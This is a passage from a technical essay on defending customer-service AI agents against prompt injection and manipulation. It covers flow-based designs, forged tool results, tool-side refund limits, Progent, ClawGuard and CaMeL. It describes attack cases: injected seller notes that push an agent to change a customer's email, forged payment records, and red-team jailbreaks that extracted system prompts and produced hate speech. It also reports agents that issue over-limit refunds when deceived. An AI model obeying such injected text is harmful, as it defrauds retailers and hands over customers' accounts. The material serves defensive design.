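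The model has no command for "issue the refund now" or "skip the delivery check", and it can express the supervisor's approval only if the developers have created a slot for it. In that case, `SetSlot(supervisor_approved, true)` is a valid command, and a flow that relies on the slot will issue the refund. Rasa's *Enterprise-Grade Security*, a white paper on CALM, describes "Controlled Slots" that prevent such overwriting. Developers need to protect every slot that records a decision by the company, because a model under an attacker's influence will set any slot it is allowed to.

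Other harms remain even with protected slots. A refund flow that accepts the customer's reason without checking it will refund false claims. The model might also swap two order numbers, or start a cancellation when the customer only asked whether one was possible. Asking the customer to confirm catches honest mistakes like these, but it doesn't prevent fraud because a dishonest customer will also confirm.

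In the third design, the same message goes to a model that can call `issue_refund` itself. The system prompt includes an instruction to check the delivery record first, and a good model usually follows it. If the claim about the supervisor leads the model to skip that step, it can produce a valid call to refund the lamp, and only a check inside the tool can stop the payment.

The seller's note is also less dangerous in CALM than in a free design, because the software that fetches an order does not have to show the note to the model. But if a reply displays the note to the customer, the note becomes part of the transcript, which the model reads on the next turn. The model could then start the `change_email` flow with the seller's address in the slot. A flow that asks for a code sent to the customer's old address would still stop the takeover.

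### Two tests, both designed by Rasa

To evaluate CALM, Bocklisch and colleagues built an assistant for a travel rewards bank account twice, once with CALM, using GPT-4, and once with an older design based on an intent classifier. They ran both versions through 71 test conversations of 2 to 19 turns. The CALM version passed 68 (95.8%) and the older design passed 34 (47.9%). The CALM version also needed less code and data, 1,169 lines compared with 1,713.

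The authors warn against relying too much on these figures. They used the tests as a guide when writing both assistants, and the tests vary what customers do but not how they phrase it. Lines of code are also a crude measure of effort. The figures reveal almost nothing about security because none of them measures how often attacks succeed. They do show why a company would accept a language model in place of a classifier.

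In October 2025 Rasa published a security test by Lakera, an AI security company, that compares the second and third designs. Rasa designed the comparison and built both agents, which were mock assistants for buying and financing a car. One used flows, with a language model to rephrase its template replies. The other was a model with a tightly worded system prompt and free use of its tools. Both could search the web, and neither had additional guardrails. Lakera's testers attacked them through the chat in September 2025 and rated their findings in seven categories.

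| Category | Flow-based agent | Prompt-only agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection and jailbreaks | Medium | High |
| Information disclosure | None | High |
| Content safety | None | High |
| Criminal and dangerous instructions | Low | High |
| Intellectual property | Low | High |
| Application and agent abuse | Low | High |
| System and infrastructure attacks | None | High |

The testers got the prompt-only agent to reveal its system prompt and tools, write hate speech and explain how to hot-wire a car. They often had to lead it away from its task over many turns. The flow-based agent's worst failures came from the rephraser. The testers made the agent introduce itself as "AceCryptoBot", answer in Spanish and add a line of a Taylor Swift song. However, the rephraser kept only 90 characters of each exchange, which left little room for instructions, and developers can switch it off. The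 testers also triggered several flows at once by packing many requests into one message. An attacker could do this to run up costs while staying under a limit on the number of messages.

The difference is large and in the expected direction, but the seven "High" ratings exaggerate it. Lakera's report doesn't give the number of attempts or the attack success rate. The prompt-only agent exposed other customers' credit scores, but Lakera concedes that no production system would give an agent such unrestricted access. Another "High" rating was for a request that stalled the agent for 45 seconds and blocked all other users, which Lakera blamed on how this particular agent handled requests. Both problems came from the surrounding software, so we can learn little from them about letting a model choose its tools. The test also focused on direct manipulation through the chat, so it is weak evidence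 about attacks like the seller's note.

Lakera found that the Rasa agent's rigidity sometimes made it less adaptable and less helpful. Rasa's marketing leaves this out. In *Rasa Agent Significantly Outperforms Prompt-Based LLM in Security Test*, Goerz (2025) writes that Lakera's report found the agent reliable "without sacrificing flexibility".

### Forged history and where to keep the state

Many of the attacks on the prompt-only agent used fake system and user messages. A related attack forges tool results. *From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026), a post for the security company Akamai, describes such an attack on an invented travel agent called Varda. Varda's system prompt forbids it to confirm a booking without a record of successful payment. The attacker first works out this rule by asking about the booking process and watching what Varda refuses. He then learns that the booking tool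 requires a transaction number, which normally comes from the payment tool. Finally, he adds a fabricated payment result to the conversation history, and the model accepts it as the required payment and moves on to ticketing.

Varda is fictional, so the example cannot show how often this would work on a real airline. But the same weakness is easy to find in a real system, because the record of the payment is just text in the model's input.

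An attacker can put a forgery there in two ways. The first is to type something into the chat that looks like a tool result. The model may identify it as coming from the customer, but this depends a lot on the model and the surrounding wording. Pydantic's *Messages and chat history*, the documentation for a toolkit for building agents, includes the company's own measurements. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refrained from acting on a typed copy of a tool result in only 12 of 24 runs. When the toolkit gave its real results a distinctive name and attached a warning to copies, the model refrained in all 24. In another experiment, Pydantic added one sentence to the prompt to vouch for a different kind of message. Qwen3 Next 80B, which had not acted on a forged tool result without that sentence, did so in 22 of 24 runs with it.

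The attacker's other option is to alter the conversation history. Some chat interfaces send the full conversation back to the server with every request, as Pydantic notes, and a customer can change anything her browser sends. If the server accepts a forged tool result as a tool message, the result reaches the model with the same markers as a real one. There may then be no difference between the two, in which case training can't help the model tell them apart.

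In some software, an attacker could trigger a tool call without having to fool the model. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* warns that in the toolkit's Python version, if the last message in the history contains a tool call, the agent runs it directly, with arguments chosen by whoever wrote the message. AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) describes the same kind of flaw in Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a commercial service for running agents. Until the end of July 2026, a logged-in user could add a tool call to a request and the service would execute it without involving the model, though only if the tool was configured for that agent. Amazon now rejects such requests.

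Cleaning the conversation history a customer sends is a weaker solution than refusing to accept it. Pydantic's toolkit had a function that removed unfinished tool calls from history sent by the browser. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-65975* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, an unfinished call could remain in the history and run if the function dropped the message after it. Strands Agents also warns that removing tool calls leaves forged results in place.

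The retailer should therefore keep both the history and the dialogue state on its server. The browser sends only the new message and a session identifier, and the server checks that the session belongs to the logged-in customer before loading the history and state. Keeping them on the server matters as much for flows as for a free model. If the browser holds the state, a thief can set "identity verified" to true, and the flow will carry out every step that follows. The stored copy also needs protection. Microsoft warns developers using its Agent Framework that someone who compromises the storage could change the roles of messages to make them more trusted.

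Server-side state can also go stale. Rasa's white paper describes replay attacks, in which someone reuses an authentication code or another valid input later in the session, and recommends checking slots again when a new flow begins. If the retailer's customer enters a code to change her email address, the code should authorize only that change. If the assistant just records "verified" and leaves it set, anyone who sits down at her computer an hour later can use that permission.

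### What flows cost

Someone has to write the flows. The smallest transfer flow in the CALM paper has three steps. A more realistic version also checks the balance, asks for the amount again if there isn't enough money, asks for confirmation and handles a failed transfer. The demonstration bank assistant needed 14 flows and 47 slots, and a large retailer would need many more. Each change to the returns policy means editing and testing a flow, whereas with a model that isn't restricted to flows it may only mean editing a paragraph.

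A flow-based agent is less helpful to a customer whose request fits no flow. In Lakera's test, the prompt-only agent gave better answers about a complicated family car purchase, while the flow-based agent kept to its process and sometimes repeated financing questions. The flow-based agent did get customers through the standard steps faster. A retailer's flow-based agent would probably be just as frustrating for a customer who wants half her order delivered to her sister.

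Zeng and Yan (2025) argue in *ADL* for giving the model more control. ADL is a language for describing chatbots, mostly in plain English, that customer-service staff can write without being programmers. Zeng and Yan say that developers cannot foresee everything customers will do, and that bots with rigid flow control "will fall apart" once customers have more freedom. They also expect models to execute written business rules accurately, and to do so more accurately as they improve.

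The first argument is stronger against old scripted systems than against CALM, whose repair patterns handle corrections and changes of subject, but it still applies to requests that no flow covers. The second is an empirical claim. Benchmarks such as τ-bench test it by having a model serve simulated customers under a written policy. But a model that follows the policy perfectly for honest customers may still break it for someone who has spent a week finding wording that gets around it. Zeng and Yan don't let the model control every interaction freely either, since ADL includes flow agents for interactions that must follow fixed steps.

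### Choosing a design for each job

A company can combine designs within one assistant, and Rasa's platform supports this. In *Why AI Agent Architecture Matters More Than You Think*, Goerz (2025) suggests leaving open-ended conversations to a prompted model and running identity checks and payments as fixed processes. Rasa also supports intent classifiers alongside the model, and says that CALM works with fine-tuned models as small as Llama 8B because the model only has to produce a few commands. Microsoft's Agent Framework lets the model call any tool by default, but developers can require human approval for risky ones. Developers can also script only parts of a conversation with NVIDIA's Colang, a language for writing dialogue rails.

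The most important criterion is what happens if the model gets the job wrong. A flow is worth the effort where a mistake costs money, cannot be undone or harms someone other than the person chatting. It is also the better choice where the company can write down the steps in advance and an auditor may later ask whether employees or software followed them. Letting the model control the conversation suits jobs that vary widely and where mistakes do little harm, such as helping a customer choose between two tents. Jobs that require reading outsiders' text need more caution than their subject suggests, because a harmless question about delivery can lead the model to read the seller's note.

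With this approach, the retailer's assistant can use `change_email`, `cancel_order` and `issue_refund` only through flows. `send_transcript` can be a flow with a single step that always uses the address on the account. A model that isn't restricted to flows can answer questions about products and deliveries, with `find_order` limited to the customer's own orders. Unusual refund requests go to an employee at first, and the team can write new flows for the kinds that keep coming up.

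Flows will not fix a bad process. A flow that lacked the same address check as Meta's code would have sent the reset links just as reliably. In mixed designs, the free model may also gain access to the tools the flows were meant to protect. It should be able to start the refund flow but not to call `issue_refund`. If a developer later gives it that tool so that customers have to answer fewer questions, attackers can bypass the refund flow, even though the flow will still pass all its tests.

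## Limiting what the assistant's tools will do

OpenAI recommends placing the same controls on an AI agent as on a human support worker, such as a cap on refunds. The cap works even when a customer has deceived or frightened the worker.

A successful deception is easier to repeat on the assistant than on human workers. A dishonest caller has to deceive workers one at a time, and the next may be harder to fool. Wording that fools the assistant will probably work again, and the same person can open hundreds of chats at once. The retailer therefore needs to limit what the assistant can do across all conversations, as well as in each one.

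These limits belong inside the tools. A check inside `issue_refund` applies to every caller, while a flow protects the tool only if nothing else can call it. In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) tested a request for a $1,200 refund where the limit was $500. The refund went through in 54 of 60 trials across six models when the tool had no limit of its own, but no refund above $500 went through when the platform enforced the limit. The researchers work for the company behind the platform and tested a simulation of it, but it is hardly surprising that an enforced limit worked. The high failure rate without one suggests that a company shouldn't count on the model to stop an excessive refund.

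### Five checks, in order

The first check is the customer's identity. The login page establishes it, and the server stores it in the session, where nothing in the conversation can change it.

Next, each tool needs to act with that customer's identity. A common shortcut is to connect the assistant to the database through a shared service account that can read every order. `find_order` then returns any order whose number the model supplies, so a stranger's address is exposed if the model supplies the wrong number. A safer design attaches a short-lived token to each call. The login system issues the token, which opens only this customer's records, and the model never sees it. If an impostor gets the model to look up somebody else's order, the tool returns an empty result.

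Identity can also determine which tools a session has. In another test by Stettler and colleagues, a user made an ordinary support request, then claimed that his manager had verbally approved deleting some accounts. The models behaved safely in 58.3% of trials when every tool was available, and in all 60 trials when the session's permissions, fixed before the first message, excluded the administrator's tools.

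The third check compares every argument with the database. *LEANGUARD* (2026) expresses the retail policy of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, as 17 rules that software can check. For example, a customer can cancel only her own pending orders and return only her own delivered ones. The same kind of check stops the forged payment in Amit's example of the travel agent Varda. Amit recommends that the booking tool look up the transaction number itself instead of trusting the conversation. It should also check that the payment was for this booking and that nobody has used it before, or an attacker could supply the number of a real but unrelated payment.

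The software should also check where a refund goes. In an example from *LedgerAgent* (2026), a customer who paid with a gift card wants $989.70 refunded to his Mastercard. The software rejects the agent's tool call with an explanation, and the agent then offers a refund to the gift card, which the customer accepts. Requiring refunds to go to the original payment method also makes stolen accounts less valuable, because any refund a thief obtains goes back to the victim.

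The fourth check limits how much money goes out and how often. The fifth requires a confirmation that the model cannot supply. An argument such as `confirmed = true` gives no protection because an injected instruction can make the model write it. A typed "yes" is only slightly better if the model determines what the customer agreed to. The confirmation should come from a button or code box outside the chat that sends the answer straight to the server. *LEANGUARD* requires each call that needs approval to have an unused confirmation, so one "yes" can't authorize two refunds.

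The pseudocode below puts these checks together for two tools. The limits are illustrative, and "refuse", "ask" and "escalate" all end the call.

```
issue_refund(item_id):
    customer = session.customer            # set by the login code
    item = database.find_item(item_id)
    refuse if customer is missing or item.buyer != customer
    refuse unless item.status is "returned" or "lost by courier"
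    amount = item.price_paid               # never taken from the model
    ask customer unless she has confirmed (item, amount)
    lock the refund records:
        refuse if item.refunded
        escalate if refunds(customer, 30 days) + amount > $100
        escalate if refunds(everyone, 24 hours) + amount > $5,000
        use up the confirmation and record the refund
    pay amount to item.original_payment_method

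change_email(new_address):
    customer = session.customer
    refuse if customer is missing or new_address is malformed
    unless she has entered a valid code for new_address:
        email a code, naming new_address, to customer.email
        ask customer for the code in a box outside the chat
    use up the code
    old_address = customer.email
    customer.email = new_address
    email old_address a link that reverses the change
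```

The model supplies only one argument to each tool. Without the lock, an attacker could send two requests at once, and both could pass the limit before the software records either refund. The verification code for `change_email` goes to the old address, which avoids the error in the Meta takeovers. It works for only one new address and should expire after a few minutes or a few wrong guesses. A customer who has lost access to her old mailbox cannot use this tool and needs an employee to verify her another way.

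### What an attacker with 200 accounts can take

Suppose an attacker controls 200 accounts and has found a false claim that passes every other check. For instance, he buys goods and returns empty boxes, which the warehouse records as returned goods. Under the illustrative limit of $100 per customer in 30 days, his accounts could collect 200 × $100 = $20,000. But the retailer pays out at most $5,000 to all customers combined in 24 hours, so he gets only $5,000 on the first day.

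If nobody notices, he can take another $5,000 on each of the next three days. Every account has then reached its limit, and he gets nothing more until the 30 days are over, so the limit per customer determines his total for the month. With N accounts, the most he can take in d days, up to 30, is the smaller of $100 × N and $5,000 × d.

| Accounts | Most in one day | Limit that binds | Most in 30 days | Limit that binds |
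|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $2,000 | Per customer | $2,000 | Per customer |
| 200 | $5,000 | Total | $20,000 | Per customer |
| 2,000 | $5,000 | Total | $150,000 | Total |

The retailer needs both a limit per customer and a limit on total refunds. An attacker with 2,000 accounts could take $200,000 in an afternoon if there were no total limit, and even a few accounts could take the full $5,000 every day if there were no limit per customer. The real losses would be lower, because these figures assume that no honest customer gets a refund in the meantime. The total limit has to cover a rolling 24 hours, because if it reset at midnight, the attacker could take $10,000 within a few minutes.

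An attacker can also exhaust the total limit every morning to prevent honest customers from getting automatic refunds for the rest of the day. This is why the pseudocode passes requests over the limit to an employee instead of refusing them.

A company can choose its limits by replaying past requests. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) describes a simulated refund agent that made 847 requests to other systems while handling 200 customer requests. The software allowed 423, denied 312 and escalated 112. Replaying these requests with the refund limit raised from $500 to $1,000 showed that 89 of the denied ones would have gone through. The retailer can do the same with its tool-call logs, though it should first remove any requests it knows to be fraudulent.

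### Progent and ClawGuard

Writing checks by hand is practical for five tools but much harder for an assistant with hundreds of tools and tasks that nobody has listed in advance. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore puts a separate layer of rules between the model and its tools. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and allows or forbids the calls that match. Progent checks every call against these rules, and rules that forbid take precedence. A call that matches no rule fails with an error message that lets the agent try something else.

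People write Progent's permanent rules, and a language model adds more for each task. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the model allows the agent only to search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent mail to Slack, so the model proposes to allow reading mail and posting to Slack. An attacker could exploit this step by injecting an instruction into another email that leads the model to allow sending mail to a stranger.

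Progent guards against this by comparing the old policy with the proposed one. If the new policy allows only calls that the old one already allowed, the change is a narrowing, and Progent applies it automatically. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. Progent tells the two apart with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver checks for a call that the new policy allows and the old one does not. Its result doesn't depend on the model, so even a model under an attacker's control cannot give the agent new permissions without approval.

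Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, another benchmark. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before on both. The researchers automatically approved every expansion in these tests to imitate a careless user, so the solver prevented none of the attacks, and the reduction came from the rules that the model wrote. The initial policy without updates brought the AgentDojo rate down to 2.5%. Manual review reduced it to zero, but the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness.

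*CLAWGUARD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids updating its rules. The company writes base rules that nothing can override, such as a ban on reading stored passwords. A model then drafts rules for the task from the user's request, before it has read any outside text, and the user can edit and confirm them. ClawGuard checks each tool call against both sets. If no rule determines whether to allow a call, ClawGuard asks the user and blocks the call if she doesn't answer in time.

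Zhao and colleagues tested ClawGuard with five models and refused every request for approval. On three benchmarks with injections in web pages and files, the models already resisted at least 92.78% of attacks without ClawGuard, which left little room for improvement. The paper claims 100% with ClawGuard on all three, but its results include 99.08% and 99.82% for two of the models on one benchmark. The gains were larger for attacks hidden in tool descriptions or in "skills", files of instructions that extend an agent. On SkillInject, a benchmark of malicious skills, the average share of attacks prevented rose from 56.67% to 86.67%.

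Strict rules also blocked some legitimate work. In separate tests without attacks, agents under ClawGuard kept 87.4% of their usual task completion with no approvals and 95.1% with up to three per task. The loss without approvals ranged from 8.1% for GPT-5.4 to 21.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2, probably because stronger models draft more precise rules. The loss may be smaller when the rules follow a known business policy. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that on τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks, enforcement improved compliance and preserved task success when agents tried to break a rule.

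Progent and ClawGuard assume that the user is honest. That suits a personal assistant, but at the retailer an impostor could write the request that the model uses to derive the rules. If he asks for a refund on a lamp he has already received, a model may reasonably decide that the task requires `issue_refund`. The retailer's developers therefore have to write the permanent rules themselves, and the model should only be able to narrow them. When a customer asks about a delivery, a model-written policy that allows only `find_order` stops the seller's note from triggering `change_email`. If the model makes the policy too narrow, the customer has to wait or ask again, but the mistake doesn't give anyone extra permissions.

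A model can also help developers write the permanent rules. *NOMOS* (2026) compiles a company's written policy into tool-call checks that run without a model. Some other systems use a model to interpret the rules at each call, which gives an attacker another model to mislead. A mistake in a compiled rule will recur in every conversation, but developers can find it by testing before any customer uses the assistant. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes a related criticism of Progent, that its guarantees depend on people writing correct and complete policies.

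### Limiting what leaves in a web address

An assistant that is allowed to open web pages or display images can leak data through a web address, as in EchoLeak and ForcedLeak. A list of trusted websites only partly prevents this. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a trusted site may redirect the request to an attacker's site. A strict list also produces many false alarms, which can teach people to click through warnings.

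OpenAI's Safe Url checks the exact address instead. A separate crawler, with no access to users' conversations, builds an index of addresses it finds on the public web. If an address is already in the index, ChatGPT loads it automatically, because it probably does not contain the user's private data. Otherwise the agent has to try another page, or the user sees a warning that the link may include information from the conversation. This limits leaks through the address, but a page in the index can still contain an injection.

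Small leaks remain possible. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post by a researcher who reported the image channel to OpenAI in early 2023, notes that the choice among several public addresses can itself convey information. He suggests blocking repeat visits to the same address within a session, which would slow such a leak, and warns that developers may forget to use the check. OpenAI's first version of the check, from December 2023, was missing from its macOS and iOS apps.

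The retailer does not need a web index because its assistant has little reason to link to other sites. The retailer can limit the chat window to a fixed set of images on its own server and use code to build links to orders and help articles from their numbers. The model then cannot write its own web addresses.

### When people approve without reading

The same person often has to approve many harmless requests before a dangerous one appears. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and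 only 13.6% refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic used these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic classifier, and the testers were not risking their own code. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only 3 read them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with AI agents and found that in 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking.

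A customer of the retailer may see one confirmation a year, so she is less likely to develop this habit than the employee who approves escalated refunds, who may see hundreds in a week. Raising the automatic limits would give him fewer cases and more time for each, but attacks that got through would cause larger losses.

A careful person can still approve a harmful action if the approval prompt doesn't show its consequence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injected note leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

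They gave 80 volunteers 12 such decisions each, half of them unsafe, with 20 people using each of four designs.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The tool's exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Arguments, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% |

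Most of the improvement came from adding information. The difference between the last two designs could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best design, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, and a typical decision took 33 seconds instead of 16.

Hossain and colleagues recommend taking the details from a trusted record instead of the agent's own description. The retailer should do the same in the email that contains the code for `change_email`. The email should give the new address and explain that whoever controls it will be able to reset the account's password. A message that said only "Enter this code to confirm your request" would hide that danger. Fixed code has to write the email, because a model under the seller's influence could describe the change as a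 delivery update.

### Harm that satisfies every rule

The attacker who returns empty boxes breaks none of the rules in `issue_refund`, because he owns the orders, the warehouse has recorded the returns, and he will confirm when asked. Only the limits or a suspicious employee could stop him. Shi and colleagues exclude a similar attack from Progent's scope, in which an attacker steers an agent toward his own product among several legitimate choices. They removed two such attacks from their AgentDojo tests.

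Some attacks need no suspicious tool call. Zhao and colleagues list six that still succeeded against ClawGuard. In one, a malicious skill made the agent skip its review of websites about sustainable energy and give them high scores. The agent was allowed to write reviews, so the harm was only in the text. Checks on tools cannot catch this, or stop the retailer's assistant from repeating a false discount from a reader's comment.

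An attacker can also use the assistant to trick a customer into confirming an action herself. Suppose a seller's note leads the model to tell her that the boots she ordered from a rival have been recalled and that she should cancel the order. She owns the order and it has not shipped, so `cancel_order` accepts the request when she presses the button. A confirmation prompt that names the boots and the refund would not reveal the lie. The retailer could make cancellations reversible for an hour, which would help if she learned the truth in time. To prevent the attack, the retailer has to keep the seller's note from influencing what the assistant tells her.

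## Keeping untrusted text away from privileged actions

David C endorses the rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. This rule has to cover reading data as well as taking actions, because a model that knows a customer's address can reveal it. If several parties wrote the text, the model should keep only the privileges they all share. It should never gain privileges from what it reads, because then a message forged in a manager's name would let it issue refunds.

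Product reviews are the easiest case for the retailer. A reviewer has no rights over anyone's order, so the model that reads reviews gets none of the five tools and no customer data. A supplier has slightly more rights. Suppliers may confirm that they have received returned goods, so a model that reads a supplier's email could record this, provided the shop has checked that the email is really from the supplier. The model could not issue a refund or change the address on an account.

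An old support ticket is harder because several people wrote it. If the assistant retrieves another customer's ticket because it describes a similar problem, the model should lose access to the current customer's account while it reads that ticket. Even a ticket in the customer's own name may quote a stranger's email or date from a time when someone else had taken over the account.

Taken literally, the rule would make the retailer's assistant nearly useless. To answer the question about order 48213, the model reads both the customer's message and the seller's note, and the customer and the seller share almost no privileges. The note stays in the model's input, so the model could not regain its privileges on the next turn. The retailer therefore has to divide the work so that the model with the tools never reads the note.

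### Six design patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to keep untrusted text away from privileged actions. In all six, untrusted text that an agent has read must be unable to trigger any harmful action. The researchers doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable safety guarantees, so each pattern makes the agent less flexible.

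| Pattern | What the model may see | When the plan becomes fixed | What the assistant loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The user's request, but no results | Developers list the possible actions in advance, and the model picks from them | Requests that nobody foresaw, and replies that interpret the results |
| Plan-then-execute | The request, then the results of tool calls | After the request, before any results | The ability to change course after reading a result |
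| Map-reduce | A separate model sees each document, and the final step sees only restricted answers | Before any model reads a document | Details that do not fit the restricted answers |
| Dual LLM | The model with tools sees the request and the names of variables, and a second model without tools sees the untrusted text | The model with tools plans without seeing the text | Decisions that need the model with tools to understand the text |
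| Code-then-execute | The request, while other models process the untrusted text | When the model has written a complete program | Cases that the program does not cover |
| Context-minimization | The request at first, and later only the results and a reduced version of the request | When the model has turned the request into a query | Replies that respond to how the customer put the question |

Plan-then-execute is the easiest to add to an existing assistant, but it still leaves the attacker a lot of influence. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss, the plan contains one call to read the calendar and one to email the boss. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a recipient, but it can change the email's contents. At the retailer, such a plan would protect `change_email` from the seller's note, but the note could still make the assistant give the customer a false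 delivery date.

### The paper's customer-service cases

One of the ten case studies in Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' paper is a furniture retailer's chatbot that answers questions, files returns and cancels orders. They assume the bot searches only the company's own documents, not product reviews, so they mainly worry about the customer's message. A customer might coax the bot into saying something embarrassing and post a screenshot. An attacker might also trick an innocent customer into pasting a malicious prompt that makes the bot leak the customer's data through a link or an image.

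The first design puts a classifier in front of the bot to reject messages that aren't about furniture. The classifier gives one verdict for the whole message, so an attacker can combine a question about sofas with an unrelated request.

The action-selector pattern is stricter. The software compares each message with a list of approved requests, runs the closest match if it is close enough, and sends the result directly to the customer. If the retailer used this for delivery questions, code would display the status and date of order 48213, and no model would read the seller's note. An attacker can manipulate the comparison, but only to trigger a request on the list. That protects the retailer if the list contains only safe requests. If it includes refunds, the retailer also needs the checks inside `issue_refund`. CALM's commands to flows work similarly but are more flexible, because they can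 also fill slots.

Context-minimization lets a model write the reply, but the software deletes the user's message first. In the paper's example, a customer asks for a quote on a new car and tries to talk the bot into a huge discount. The model turns the request into a database query. When the model then presents the offers, its context no longer includes the argument for a discount.

The reduced request can still carry an attack. The paper shows this with a medical chatbot that summarises a patient's symptoms for a doctor and later explains the doctor's answer to the patient. If the summary is free text, the patient's injection can survive in it. The designers can delete the summary too, or allow only fixed fields with no open-ended text. The retailer could reduce a message to "delivery date, order 48213", but then a customer who mentions needing the boots for a funeral on Friday will get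 a reply that ignores the funeral. Deleting her message doesn't remove the seller's note, so code also has to remove the note from the order record before a model writes the reply.

Both customers and hotels can attack the paper's booking assistant. A customer may ask for a table and also tell the assistant to list other customers' recorded allergies. Giving the assistant only that customer's access rights stops this. A hotel may write in its description that the assistant should always book it, or choose the expensive suite. Under the dual-LLM or code-then-execute pattern, the assistant commits to a plan first, and a model without tools then rates each hotel against the customer's criteria. A dishonest hotel can still inflate its rating, but it cannot make the assistant book the suite.

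Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend map-reduce for product reviews. One model call reads each review alone and answers fixed questions, such as whether a toaster is easy to use, and software adds up the answers. An injected review can give the toaster top marks in every category, just as an ordinary dishonest review can. If 200 reviews count equally, each can change the share that finds the toaster easy to use by at most half a percentage point. But someone has to choose suitable categories, and a warning that the toaster caught fire is lost if none of them covers safety.

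### A refund under CaMeL

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich developed in 2025, is the best-known version of code-then-execute. It combines a program with two models and labels the data. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that the labels are necessary because separating the models protects the choice of tool calls, but an attacker may still manipulate the data that goes into a correctly chosen call.

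Suppose a customer has returned a $90 mirror and a $15 lamp to an outside seller. They have agreed that he will refund the mirror and replace the lamp. She asks the retailer's assistant to refund the item named in the seller's email. The retailer has added a read-only tool for finding such emails. The privileged model sees her message and the descriptions of the tools, but not the email, and writes a program. An illustrative version looks like this:

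```
order  = find_order(51906)
email  = find_seller_email(order)
choice = ask_quarantined_model(
             "Which item does the seller agree to refund?",
             email, allowed_answers = order.item_ids)
issue_refund(choice)
```

The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It stores the order and the email in variables without showing their contents to the privileged model. On the third line, it passes the email to the quarantined model, which has no tools and must answer with one of the two item numbers. An instruction in the email to change the customer's email address may fool the quarantined model, but that model can still only return an item number, and the program contains no call to `change_email`.

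In CaMeL, each value carries a label, called a capability, that lists where the value came from and who may read it. The order number came from the customer, and the email came from the seller. The interpreter tracks which values depend on others, so it records that `choice` depends on the seller's email, even though `choice` is only an item number.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that developers write for that tool. The function receives the call, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. A policy for `issue_refund` could allow an item number that came from the customer and deny one that a seller's text determined. An email tool's policy could compare the recipient with the list of permitted readers to stop a program from sending a customer's home address to a stranger.

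Suppose the seller dishonestly names the $15 lamp. The program is correct, and the lamp passes the ownership and return checks inside `issue_refund`. The label is the only sign that an outsider chose the item. The retailer can ask the customer whether she wants $15 for the lamp, and she will probably notice the mistake. The version of `issue_refund` in the previous section asks every customer to confirm. With labels, the retailer could ask only when an outsider's text has influenced the refund, so customers would see fewer prompts and might read them more carefully.

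CaMeL checks a policy only when the program reaches the tool call. A program may therefore cancel an order and then find that it is not allowed to issue the refund. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the program starts. Their software, CaMeLoT, converts the program into a map of its possible paths and tests rules on all of them. One rule for a payment tool is:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

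In the rule, AG means "at every step of every path", so the program may never make a payment whose recipient or amount depends on untrusted data. If a path breaks the rule, the privileged model receives a description of that path and rewrites the program. CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe program. While the program runs, CaMeL still has to check rules that depend on actual values.

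### Results with and without CaMeL

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested attacks on AgentDojo, the benchmark Shi and colleagues used for Progent. They divided the benchmark's tools among several cooperating agents and ran 949 attacked tasks per model with CaMeL and 949 without it. They set no policies, so their results reflect only the effect of keeping untrusted text away from the planning model.

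| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

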